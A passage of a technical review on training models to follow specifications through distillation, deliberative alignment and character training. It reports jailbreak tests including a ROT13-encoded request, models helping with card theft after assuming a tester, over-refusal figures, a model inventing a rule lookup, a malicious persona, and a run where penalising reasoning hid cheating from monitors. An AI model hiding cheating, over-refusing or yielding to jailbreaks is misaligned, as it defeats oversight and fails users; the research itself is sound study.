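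The safety result for Llama-3.2-3B probably has a simpler cause. Without the prompt, the model scored 30.7 percent on yes-or-no questions, well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. It may have refused to judge hateful text or failed to put its answer in the required form. Either kind of student can learn to give a usable answer, and both ended at about 83 percent. On-policy training scored 83.1 against 83.3, a difference equivalent to one question in 500, so the two are effectively tied. By the same standard, its leads of 1.1 and 1.5 points elsewhere in the table are weak evidence in its favour.

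### Whose text and which direction

Ye and colleagues trained their on-policy students on text the students generated themselves, using reverse KL, and their off-policy students on the teacher's text, using forward KL. Because both the text and the loss differed, either could have produced the on-policy students' advantage.

Piskorz and colleagues varied the direction of the KL divergence and the source of the training text separately. They trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, then used them as teachers for students with 1 billion parameters. With forward KL, average accuracy was between 71 and 73 percent regardless of the source of the text. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35 to 72 percent, depending on the source of the text and the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. The best results were 72 percent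 on-policy and 73 percent off-policy.

Piskorz and colleagues also found a different explanation for forgetting, the learning rate. At the lower of two rates, scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, five times as large, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a finer comparison on the arithmetic task, off-policy students forgot slightly less than on-policy ones in nearly every pairing at the same rate. This conflicts with Ye and colleagues' results, although the two groups trained different kinds of student. Piskorz and colleagues' students learned from larger, specially trained teachers, not from their own prompted behaviour. A developer who sees forgetting should try a lower learning rate before switching to on-policy generation.

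Training on the student's own text did help when Piskorz and colleagues gave the students a harder version of the arithmetic task. Students trained this way were 10 to 15 percent more accurate, with either direction of KL. Replies in most of these experiments were around 100 tokens long, so errors had little room to build up. In a single run on mathematics problems with replies of about 600 tokens, on-policy reverse KL gave the best result. Specifications matter most in unfamiliar situations and long conversations, so these two results may be more relevant than the average scores.

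Results were less encouraging in the experiment closest to distilling a rule, in which the researchers instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish but left that instruction out of the student's input. Three of the four combinations of text source and KL direction produced students that nearly always answered in Spanish, but the student trained with reverse KL on its own text mostly kept answering in English.

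This probably happened because the student began its replies in English, and a teacher given the start of an English sentence tends to finish it in English, whatever its prompt says. The student could therefore match the teacher at almost every position without learning the language rule. This is useful if the language was an incidental feature of the teacher's prompt, because the student picks up fewer unintended habits. But if the developer wanted to train that rule, the method has failed despite the low loss.

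For the records clause, on-policy reverse KL should work well for stopping a student that sometimes invents readings, but it may work badly for getting the student to suggest something it never mentions, such as measuring the milk's temperature now.

### When on-policy training fails

*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines the common version of reverse KL that scores only the token the student picked. If the teacher favors a token that the student gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, the student will pick it at a given point in only about six of 6,400 replies, so training rarely rewards it. Comparing the two models over the whole vocabulary doesn't remove the problem, because reverse KL still scales each token's update by the student's probability for that token.

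The researchers traced one collapse to the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and its teacher, Qwen3-8B, using different special markers to end their replies. Training made the student's marker less likely without making the teacher's marker likely enough to appear, so replies grew longer and became repetitive. The student's probabilities still overlapped closely with the teacher's, because the teacher was also more likely to repeat itself when continuing repetitive text. In a batch from a similar pair of models, the end marker accounted for 32 percent of the influence that 200 tokens had on each other's updates, so a single bad position can disrupt learning elsewhere. The collapse went away when the researchers gave both models the same marker or ignored that position in training.

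A model that distills its own prompt has the same end marker as its teacher, so it won't fail in exactly this way. But a similar failure could occur if the prompt requires a fixed format, such as a tag that opens every reply. Ye and colleagues avoided this because the user's message also included the request for answer tags, so the student had it in its input.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a round of SFT first, so that the student already produces the tokens the teacher prefers. They also switch from reverse to forward KL at difficult positions. A position counts as difficult if the student gives less than 20 percent of its probability to the tokens that make up 90 percent of the teacher's, or if it badly underestimates tokens that hold more than 30 percent of the teacher's probability within that group. Switching raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and by 2.9 to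 3.4 in coding, and made each training step at most 6.8 percent slower. Using forward KL at every position did no better.

Running SFT first doesn't always help when the teacher and student are poorly matched. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared larger teachers with teachers made by giving the student further RL. After 200 updates, the loss had fallen by an average of 25.1 percent with the larger teachers and 96.2 percent with the teachers made from the student. In two cases with larger teachers, running SFT first did not improve final accuracy, which was 40.2 percent with SFT and 42.7 percent without it in one case, and 22.6 percent with SFT and 22.7 percent without it in the other.

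Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a student can approach a teacher whose weights are close enough to its own. This is fairly encouraging for a developer whose model distills its own prompt. But they didn't test prompted teachers, and a long specification could change a model's behaviour in ways that no small change to its weights would reproduce.

The choice of training questions matters too. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on competition problems the students were failing. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even as the KL kept falling. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when the training wasn't concentrated on failures. This may be because, as the title suggests, a teacher that reads a reply with a mistake in it can continue the mistake instead of correcting it. A developer who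 keeps only the scenarios in which the student breaks a clause could have the same problem, and should mix in scenarios in which the student follows the clause at least some of the time.

### Giving the teacher the answer

In on-policy self-distillation, such as Ye and colleagues' main method, the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information in its input. Most research on it concerns mathematics, where the extra information is usually the solution to the problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review, describes the original version, in which the student writes up to 1,024 tokens and forward KL is used to compare the teacher's and student's distributions. Forward KL can therefore be used on text the student writes. The researchers who introduced the method found that forward KL gave the largest gains.

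The main danger is that the student's answers become less varied. In one experiment that Robert and Qader cite, self-distillation raised the share of problems Qwen3-8B solved in a single attempt from 71.9 to 73.4 percent, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6 to 78.5 percent. The student became more reliable at its usual approach but lost some of the others, even though forward KL is supposed to preserve them. A likely cause is that the teacher has the solution in its input, so it assigns low probability to hesitation and exploration, and the student learns to do the same.

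Each problem has its own solution, which the student won't have at run time. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites research that attributes failures in mathematics to the student learning an average over the possible solutions, because it can't determine which one the teacher had. A specification, by contrast, is the same for every request, so the student can learn it as a constant.

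The distinction may not hold when a developer shows the teacher a different clause for each scenario. Suppose two clauses could apply to the same message. The teacher gives a certain reply a probability of 0.9 with one clause in its prompt and 0.1 with the other. If both clauses occur equally often in training, forward KL is lowest when the student gives that reply a probability of 0.5, which doesn't match the teacher's probability under either clause. The request should therefore contain enough detail to show which clause applies. Showing the teacher notes about what a scenario is testing is even riskier, because the notes resemble a solution.

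Other results from mathematics are reasons for caution. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) tested two leading methods on models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and found that the reported gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, found that it mattered little whether the worked solutions in the teacher's input reached the right answer. But when they used the same solutions as SFT text, the incorrect ones produced much weaker students. In SFT the student learns to copy the text, including its errors, so filtering matters more than in a method where the student never has to reproduce the teacher's material.

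### Matching the loss to the data

SFT is the natural choice for responses that a model has rewritten and filtered. The developer could also compute the prompted teacher's probabilities on the rewritten text and train with forward KL, but this would partly undo the rewriting, because the teacher's probabilities at each position favour what it would have written itself. If the rewrite removed "my guidelines don't allow it", the teacher may still give those words a high probability where they used to be, and the student would learn to do the same.

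Forward KL is a good choice when the prompt already produces the replies the developer wants. It extracts more information from each reply than SFT does, and it takes little more compute if the teacher's probabilities are stored. The developer needs access to those probabilities, and both models must share a vocabulary. Forward KL is also the safer starting point based on the results of Piskorz and colleagues, where it worked about equally well with every source of text and kept its accuracy at the lower learning rate.

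On-policy training makes most sense as a later stage, once the student follows the guidance in most replies but still goes wrong partway through some of them. By then the student gives the teacher's preferred tokens a reasonable probability, so reverse KL can raise it further. A developer who wants the student to keep producing several different good replies can train on the student's own text with forward KL instead.

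A fall in any of these losses doesn't by itself show that a student has learned a rule. The KL fell in Yang and colleagues' experiments while accuracy got worse, and the student that should have reasoned in Spanish could match its teacher closely while reasoning in English. For the records clause, the developer should sample a few hundred replies during training and count how many invent readings, which would expose student A's failure, and how many suggest calling the buyer, which would expose student B's.

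## Training the reasoning as well as the answer

Many models now write a chain of thought before they answer, and a developer can train on that text as well as on the answer. In December 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method for this called deliberative alignment, which they used on the company's o-series reasoning models. The teacher has a safety policy in its prompt and reasons about it in writing. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompt, and the student learns to produce the same reasoning without it.

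### Keeping the rule in the reasoning

In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the researchers started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. They sorted requests into safety categories, put the policy for the relevant category in the system prompt, and had the model write a chain of thought and an answer. A judge model that was also given the policy scored the results, and the researchers discarded the poor ones. They then removed the system prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, none of which a person had written or labelled.

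In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answered more requests and the judge, which still had the policy in its input, supplied the reward. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, compares this stage to reinforcement learning from human feedback with an AI in place of the human raters.

Here is how one training example might look for the invented clause on records, before and after the deletion.

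| Part of the example | While the teacher writes | While the student trains |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The clause: correct gaps openly, never help make up entries, because people who weren't there will rely on the record | Empty |
| Request | What to put in a three-hour gap in the dairy's temperature log | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | "The buyer will rely on this log. The records policy says to correct gaps openly and never make up entries. Writing 3 degrees would be making one up, even if it's probably right." | Unchanged |
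| Answer | Leave the gap, explain it, measure the milk now and call the buyer | Unchanged |

The clause has gone from the input, but the chain of thought still states it. If x is the request, c the chain of thought and y the answer, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σ log pθ( cₜ | x, c₁ … cₜ₋₁ ) − Σ log pθ( yₜ | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

The first sum trains the student to recall the rule and reason from it, and the second trains it to answer with that reasoning in its context. If the reasoning is 400 tokens long and the answer is 100, four fifths of the terms come from the reasoning.

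Sun and colleagues deleted this kind of text before fine-tuning, but deliberative alignment keeps it on purpose, including references to a policy the student can't see.

### Recalling the rule at run time

A student model that trains only on answers has to infer the rule from examples. OpenAI argues that this takes a lot of data and that the model learns the rule's boundaries imprecisely. If it also trains on the reasoning, it can write the rule into its context and apply it to a request unlike any in the training data.

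OpenAI published a sample from o1, the first model in the series, in which a user asked how to take payments for a pornographic site without the police being able to trace them. The user had encoded the request in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and told the model to respond without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the text letter by letter, noted that running such a site might be legal but that hiding from the police suggested a crime, and checked the request against the policy on helping people break the law. It concluded that the encoding was a trick and refused.

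This approach depends on the model recalling the right rule. During data generation, the researchers' category label determined which policy the teacher received, but at run time the student has to work out the category itself. Suppose it recalls the right rule 90 percent of the time, and answers well in 98 percent of those cases and 60 percent of the others. It then answers well 94 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent if the rule were always in the prompt. A model can also recall the right rule and misapply it. Some reasoning models, asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, have assumed without any evidence that the user was a security tester and then helped.

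Recalling the guidance also uses tokens. As with Align3, the extra reasoning can cost more than reading a cached prompt, so a developer who only wants to cut running costs has little reason to choose this method.

### The results of 2024

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on tests including StrongREJECT, which uses jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules), and XSTest, which uses harmless requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. The o1 model resisted more jailbreaks than the other models without refusing more of the harmless requests. OpenAI also reported that o1's safety training carried over well to situations unlike those in its training data.

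These models differ in much more than their safety training, so we can't tell from the comparison how much deliberative alignment contributed. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's ablations, experiments that leave out one part of a method at a time. According to the paper's introduction, which the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3* reprints, the ablations showed that SFT on the reasoning gave the model "a strong prior" and that RL then refined its safety reasoning. Later researchers have used deliberative alignment as a baseline when testing training on documents about a specification.

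Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, praised the results but pointed out that the test jailbreaks predated models that reason about policies. Attackers could now design jailbreaks to mislead that reasoning. Mowshowitz also argued that the method helps a model with good aims avoid mistakes within a written set of rules, but would only make a model with bad aims better at pursuing them. A reader commented on the post that a rule such as "don't do X" gives no guidance when an action has a small chance of causing X, or when every available action breaks some rule.

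The judge is another weak point, because the same model filters the SFT data and supplies the reward in RL. If it misreads a clause, both stages train that error into the student. OpenAI checked the results against human evaluations, but only outside the training loop. The company later described refusal-centred safety training as brittle because it depends heavily on a request's apparent intent.

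### Unsafe answers left over from the original model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, applied the method to six small open models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, that didn't already write long reasoning. Seven other models wrote the reasoning for the training data. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, the students answered safely more than half the time on a significant share of the requests they had failed on a single try. They could therefore answer these requests safely, but not reliably. Many of the unsafe responses also contained safety reasoning.

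Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with the same model before training to find out where the unsafe responses came from. The two models' token probabilities (compared using KL divergence) and internal states were more similar on unsafe responses than on safe ones. They conclude that the unsafe behaviour was carried over from the original model.

They used this to choose among eight responses from the student, keeping the one whose internal state was least like the original model's. Across three sets of jailbreaks, this reduced the rate of successful attacks by 28.2, 31.3 and 35.4 percent after SFT. After RL, the reductions were 21.9, 35.3 and 48.0 percent, so RL had not removed the problem. The method requires eight times as much generation, and it lowered scores by 7.6 percent on school mathematics and 11.4 percent on general knowledge. Picking the response with the lowest perplexity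 instead, roughly the one most predictable to the student, made attacks more successful.

The comparison with the original model shows only a correlation. An unsafe response that barely engages with the rules will resemble the original model's writing, whatever made it unsafe. These students were also small and were trained through adapters on other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI trained a strong reasoning model on its own output. The same model, Llama-3-Guard-8B, filtered the data, supplied the reward and scored the tests, so any kind of harm it misses would go unnoticed at every stage. But OpenAI's recipe starts from a model with no safety training, so any original behaviour that survived the recipe would come from a model that had learned only to be helpful.

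Larger teachers gave safer responses but did not consistently produce safer students. When the smallest teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, supplied the reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter student lost between 48 and 57 percent of its score on general tests. Small teachers may save money on data, but a developer who uses one should test the student's general abilities early.

### Refusing harmless requests

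In OpenAI's account, o1 became safer without refusing more harmless requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, found that smaller models refused more harmless requests after learning rules from reasoning data. They suspect that a model trained this way comes to associate reciting a rule with refusing. They instead keep 107 safety rules in a separate document, and the model decides while reasoning whether to look any up.

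The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over five safety tests and five tests of wrongful refusal. Other researchers built STAR-1, a dataset with reasoning that cites safety rules.

| Qwen3-8B | Safe responses to risky requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| One-sentence safety reminder in the prompt | 84.2% | 12.7% |
| Rules trained in with STAR-1 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
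| STAR-1 with extra harmless examples | 84.7% | 15.2% |
| Rule lookup, no training | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| Rule lookup, after SFT | 97.2% | 15.0% |
| Rule lookup, after SFT and RL | 99.0% | 4.3% |

Training the rules into the model with STAR-1 nearly quadrupled wrongful refusals. Adding harmless examples reversed some of that increase but also erased more than a quarter of the safety gain. The final version of the lookup model did better than every other version on both safety and wrongful refusals.

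However, the improvement seems to have come from RL rather than from looking rules up. Without training, the lookup model refused more harmless requests than the STAR-1 model, and after SFT it refused about as many as the STAR-1 model trained on extra harmless examples. Wrongful refusals fell to 4.3 percent only after RL, which gave 0.5 points for a safe response to a sensitive but harmless request and another 1.0 for helping. The STAR-1 models had no such stage. A model with trained-in rules might do just as well if trained with the same rewards, which would fit OpenAI's results with o1.

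The lookup model also had an advantage in the tests, because its harmless training requests came from OR-Bench, as did the hardest refusal test. On the other four tests, wrongful refusals averaged 2.6 percent for the original model, 10.0 percent for STAR-1 and 4.1 percent for the final lookup model, so its lead over STAR-1 is smaller but remains. Models from the Qwen3-Guard family both supplied the safety rewards and judged the results.

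Wang and colleagues found two problems that could affect any model that reasons about rules. Before training, the model sometimes invented a rule and wrote as if it had looked it up, so they gave such responses a reward of zero. During RL, the model also began looking up rules too often, partly because common behaviour receives more training updates than rare behaviour. They corrected this by weighting each response according to how rare its behaviour was. If seven of eight responses look up a rule and one answers directly, the simplest version of the formula gives each lookup a weight of 0.57 and the direct answer a weight of 4, so the two behaviours have equal influence.

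### Teachers that never need to reconsider

A teacher with extra text in its prompt can also damage how a student reasons. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied on-policy self-distillation to models that write very long chains of thought, often with false starts and corrections. They used mathematics problems and put the worked solution in the teacher's prompt.

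The researchers tested the five models on problems from three mathematics competitions, with 16 attempts at each problem. Average accuracy fell in all five, by between 0.8 and 6.4 percentage points. The largest drop, from 37.2 to 30.8 percent, was in the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. When that model learned instead from a larger teacher without the solutions, its accuracy rose to 39.2 percent, so on-policy training itself was not the cause of the drop. When the larger teacher had the solutions, the model's accuracy was only 35.0 percent. A teacher with only the final answer in its prompt lowered accuracy less than one with the whole solution.

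With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained students did as well as the original models or better. With a limit of about 38,000 tokens, their responses were about a fifth shorter on average, and they lost much of the benefit of thinking longer. Training on responses written with thinking off left Qwen3-4B's accuracy almost unchanged, even though it was tested with thinking on.

Kaur and colleagues traced the loss to words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". A teacher with the solution discourages these words, and they became rarer after training. They also counted "forks", places where the most likely next token has a probability below 0.25 and the reasoning could go several ways. In Qwen3-4B, putting the solution in the prompt reduced the median share of positions that were forks from about 8.3 percent to 3.5 percent.

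These results don't apply directly to deliberative alignment, because the hidden text there is a policy rather than a solution, and OpenAI's first stage trains on the teacher's own text instead of scoring the student's. A similar loss is still plausible. A teacher with the right clause in its prompt doesn't need to write "wait, does a different rule apply here?", but a student that sometimes recalls the wrong clause does. A developer could include some examples in which the reasoning starts from the wrong clause, then identifies and corrects the mistake. In the dairy example, the reasoning might start from a rule about following the user's preferred format, then change course because the buyer will rely on the numbers.

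### What the written reasoning shows

OpenAI's researchers say the method trains models to be "right for the right reasons". In their view, the chain of thought shows which policy a model applied and how, so a developer can check its reasoning as well as its answer. If o1 had refused the encoded request because it contained a word such as "porn", its answer would have been the same, but a developer might have found the mistake in its reasoning.

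Critics worry that such training makes the reasoning less useful as evidence of how the model reached its answer. Developers read chains of thought to catch models that cheat or pursue goals they shouldn't have. A student that has practised writing careful paragraphs about policy may keep writing them whether or not they determine its answer. A commenter on Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* similarly argued that SFT could teach a model that its reasoning should look nice. The commenter was unsure how much this matters and guessed that it does little harm if SFT comes before the main RL training, as it does in deliberative alignment.

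The evidence about RL is clearer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 percent less common in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total amount of cheating also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned cheating became about four times as common. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, so penalizing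 the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

Google's run penalised reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, whereas OpenAI's SFT stage trains the model to imitate reasoning that cites a policy, so the run did not test deliberative alignment. A closer parallel to Google's run would be an RL judge that reads the chain of thought and marks down reasoning that sounds unsafe. For this reason, OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought during RL.

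Developers have accidentally broken such policies. OpenAI discovered in 2026 that graders had seen the reasoning in some RL runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for a similar mistake, which affected about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI found no clear sign that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

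The remaining concern is about rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those (about 15 per million episodes overall), and the grader had lowered the score each time, the model could have learned to stop mentioning the goal without any change in OpenAI's general measure of monitorability. Redwood's reviewer put the probability of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3 percent.

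The review describes two other ways reasoning can become unreliable, which might matter more than these accidents. Rewarding good answers can change the reasoning even when the grader never sees it, and a model trained on an earlier model's output can inherit that model's misleading reasoning. Deliberative alignment involves both kinds of training, so hiding the chain of thought from the RL judge isn't a complete safeguard.

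A developer can test directly whether the reasoning affects the answer. For the records clause, the developer deletes the sentences that state and apply the rule from a finished chain of thought, then has the model answer from what remains. If the model still tells the supervisor to leave the gap, it may have learned the answer separately from the reason. That is good for the dairy's buyer, but a well-argued chain of thought is then weak evidence of why the model answered as it did.

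## Training a character from a list of traits

The records clause covers one kind of request. A developer could instead train the model on a description of what the assistant is like, an approach developers call character training. The description might include the sentence "When I help with a record, I think about the people who will use it and weren't there." Although this sentence doesn't mention gaps or thermometers, the developer hopes that a model trained on it will leave the gap in the dairy's log blank, and will also do things nobody listed, such as marking which parts of a meeting summary are guesses.

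This hope depends on what a model learns before fine-tuning. To predict the next line of a story, a model needs some understanding of what the characters believe and want, so Anthropic compares a pretrained model to an author who has to understand every character. According to this theory, called the persona selection model, fine-tuning changes which character the assistant's replies are likely to come from. A character who worries about the dairy's buyer is probably careful about other things too. Training on stories about admirable AIs relies on the same idea. The theory also predicts that one bad trait can bring others with it.

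### Anthropic's method in 2024

The first public description of character training is Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024). Anthropic had already trained models on written principles, but those were criteria for judging answers, such as "Is the answer truthful?" (Lambert's example). For Claude 3, it added a list of traits written in the first person. One begins, "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear".

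Claude produced all the training data. It wrote messages relevant to a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude itself. It was then shown the traits, wrote several responses to each message, and ranked them by how well they fitted its character. Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. It adapted this method from Constitutional AI, in which the preference model supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

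Ranking suits traits because several replies can show concern for the people who use a record, to different degrees. Anthropic wanted to nudge Claude's general behaviour without having Claude treat the traits as rules. For political and moral questions, it rejected three simpler policies: adopting the user's views, always taking a middle position, and claiming to have no views. It instead chose broad traits such as open-mindedness, and honesty about any leanings the model has after training.

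Claude wrote the messages, answered them and ranked the answers, so a misunderstanding of a trait could affect every step. As the main check, researchers looked closely at how each trait changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic published no measurements, but it noted that many people found Claude 3 engaging to talk to and thought character training might be part of the reason.

### Eleven personas and a prompted teacher

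In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first version that outsiders could inspect and run. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to have 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones and a misaligned one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements and revised them after testing early models. Google DeepMind's traits document, by comparison, also explained how to weigh traits against each other.

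The first stage adds a comparison to context distillation. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, had the persona's statements in its system prompt, along with an instruction to express the traits without disclosing them. The researchers also wrote the opening of its reasoning, a commitment to think about its traits before answering. The student answered the same messages without the system prompt or the written opening. Each training example paired the teacher's reply, marked as chosen, with the student's, marked as rejected. The messages came from a general dataset and from a longer list written to bring out the persona.

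The training mostly changed the model's manner. The original Llama, the sarcastic version and the loving version all decline to help a user who asks where to buy steroids. The original replies "I can't help with that," the sarcastic version jokes that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the loving version gently suggests healthier approaches.

### Direct preference optimization

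Anthropic's method needs a preference model and then RL. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips both and trains on the pairs directly. Let x be the user's message, y⁺ the chosen reply and y⁻ the rejected one. As before, p₀ is the model before training and pθ is the student. The loss for one pair is

L(θ) = − log σ( β · [ log( pθ(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( pθ(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

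where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each inner logarithm measures how much more likely, or less likely, training has made a reply. The loss falls as the chosen reply gains on the rejected one. The constant β controls how large a gain it takes, and Maiya and colleagues set it to 0.1.

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen reply by 10 and lowers that of the rejected reply by 10, the bracket is 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss also falls to 0.13 if the chosen reply's log-probability drops by 10 and the rejected reply's drops by 30, which makes the chosen reply about 22,000 times less likely than at the start. Google DeepMind had much the same problem when it trained Gemini on pairs. Maiya and colleagues added a small SFT term on the chosen reply, which works against such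 a drop, and a KL penalty to keep training stable.

DPO also trains in any other difference between the two replies. Here the teacher and student were different models, so the loss pushed Llama to sound both poetic and like GLM. A developer can avoid this by prompting the student model itself with the traits and using the replies it gives with that prompt as the chosen ones.

### Reflections and conversations with a copy

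In the second stage, the student writes about itself. The researchers put the traits in its system prompt, added a line saying that it was in a reflective mood, and gave it ten requests, such as a letter to an earlier version of itself or a long biography in the style of Wikipedia. They sampled 1,000 responses to each request, for a total of 10,000 reflections. In one biography, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name is short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

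For another 2,000 transcripts, two copies of the student talked to each other for ten turns. The prompt gave them complete freedom in half of these conversations and invited them to reflect in the other half. In one, two sarcastic copies described watching paint dry in great detail. Shorter conversations were less creative, and longer ones were more likely to become too esoteric to follow.

The researchers then removed the traits from the prompts and fine-tuned the student on all 12,000 transcripts. They wanted the student to learn details of the character that the original ten statements leave out. For the records trait, a reflection might describe how the assistant feels about rounding a number, a detail no developer had thought to mention.

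Training a model on its own descriptions could exaggerate a trait more with each round. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that this rarely happened with SFT, where traits mostly persisted or faded over repeated rounds. Repeated DPO could amplify them, but restarting from the original model between rounds eliminated the effect.

### Which traits the trained models choose

Asking a model about its personality is a poor test, because models' descriptions of themselves only weakly match people's impressions of them. Maiya and colleagues instead measured revealed preferences, meaning what a model does when it has a choice. A system prompt lists two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answers an ordinary user's message, and a judge model decides which trait it chose. From 25,000 of these choices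 among about 150 traits, the researchers calculated Elo scores, the kind of ratings used in chess.

Before training, the three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. After training on the loving persona, the correlation was 0.87. The researchers conclude that character training gives different models a similar character.

That figure covers only one of the 11 personas. All three students also learned from GLM 4.5 Air, which served as the judge too. Some of the agreement could come from GLM's own manner, or from its idea of what "supportive" looks like. Training a student on GLM's replies without any persona in the prompt would help separate these effects. The researchers acknowledge that using judge models may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend adding human raters and other judges.

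The trained models also moved away from traits that their constitutions never mentioned. Training on either the loving persona or "flourishing", a persona that tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first, reduced the models' preference for arrogance. This is a small example of a list of traits affecting behaviour it doesn't mention, although it would be surprising if a model became both more loving and more arrogant.

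### Staying in character

Hostile messages can override a system prompt, so the researchers tested whether a trained persona is harder to override. They added one of eight instructions to each of 500 messages, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They then used a small classifier to predict the persona from each reply. When the persona came from a system prompt, the model often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Character training was the most robust method on average.

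They also compared it with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it writes. Steering worked well against these instructions in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The researchers had to tune its strength by hand, with settings ranging from 0.7 for Llama to 525 for Gemma.

A high score on this test means that the trait persists, which is valuable when the trait is honesty but can be a fault when it is a manner of speaking. One of the eight instructions is a polite request for "a neutral, natural tone and style", which a user might want. A prompted model that drops its sarcasm in response is behaving correctly, and a trained model that can't drop it is harder to use.

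In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, so the conversation began out of character. The user then said "Tell me more", and a trained model continued. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. The other rows give the share, with standard errors, of comparisons in which a judge found the fully trained model more coherent.

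| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In character after "Tell me more", first stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character after "Tell me more", both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than the prompted model | 89.2% ± 4.2 | 93.4% ± 4.4 | 56.5% ± 6.2 |
| More coherent than the steered model | 78.4% ± 5.2 | 94.4% ± 2.4 | 82.1% ± 6.8 |
| More coherent than the first stage only | 77.0% ± 4.1 | 75.4% ± 3.4 | 87.9% ± 3.1 |

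The second stage clearly helped, but the reason is uncertain. It added about 8 million tokens of training to the first stage's 6 million, and it included long conversations, whereas every first-stage example had a single reply. A student trained on ten-turn conversations in character should do better on a second turn, even if those conversations include no reflection on its nature. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on the same amount of ordinary conversation in character, and they say the mechanism needs more study.

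GLM also judged coherence, although the researchers discarded any verdict that changed when they swapped the order of the replies. Gemma's result against prompting is about one standard error above an even split, which is weak evidence of any advantage. The researchers had the impression that Gemma exaggerates less than the other models when prompted, which leaves less for training to improve. If a model already plays a prompted character well, training the character in may add little coherence.

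### Effects on other abilities

Maiya and colleagues tested three personas on five standard benchmarks and report little or no loss of ability, except in the misaligned persona. With that persona, Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 67.4 to 53.9 percent. The losses may be intentional, since the persona's constitution calls for misleading advice.

However, the benign personas also lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, from 54.7 percent to 47.9 with flourishing and 47.4 with loving. Both drops are more than four times the standard error of the difference, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. They also conflict with the goal of training a persona that tells hard truths. Llama's score fell by 3.0 points with flourishing and 0.5 with loving, while Gemma's rose slightly with both.

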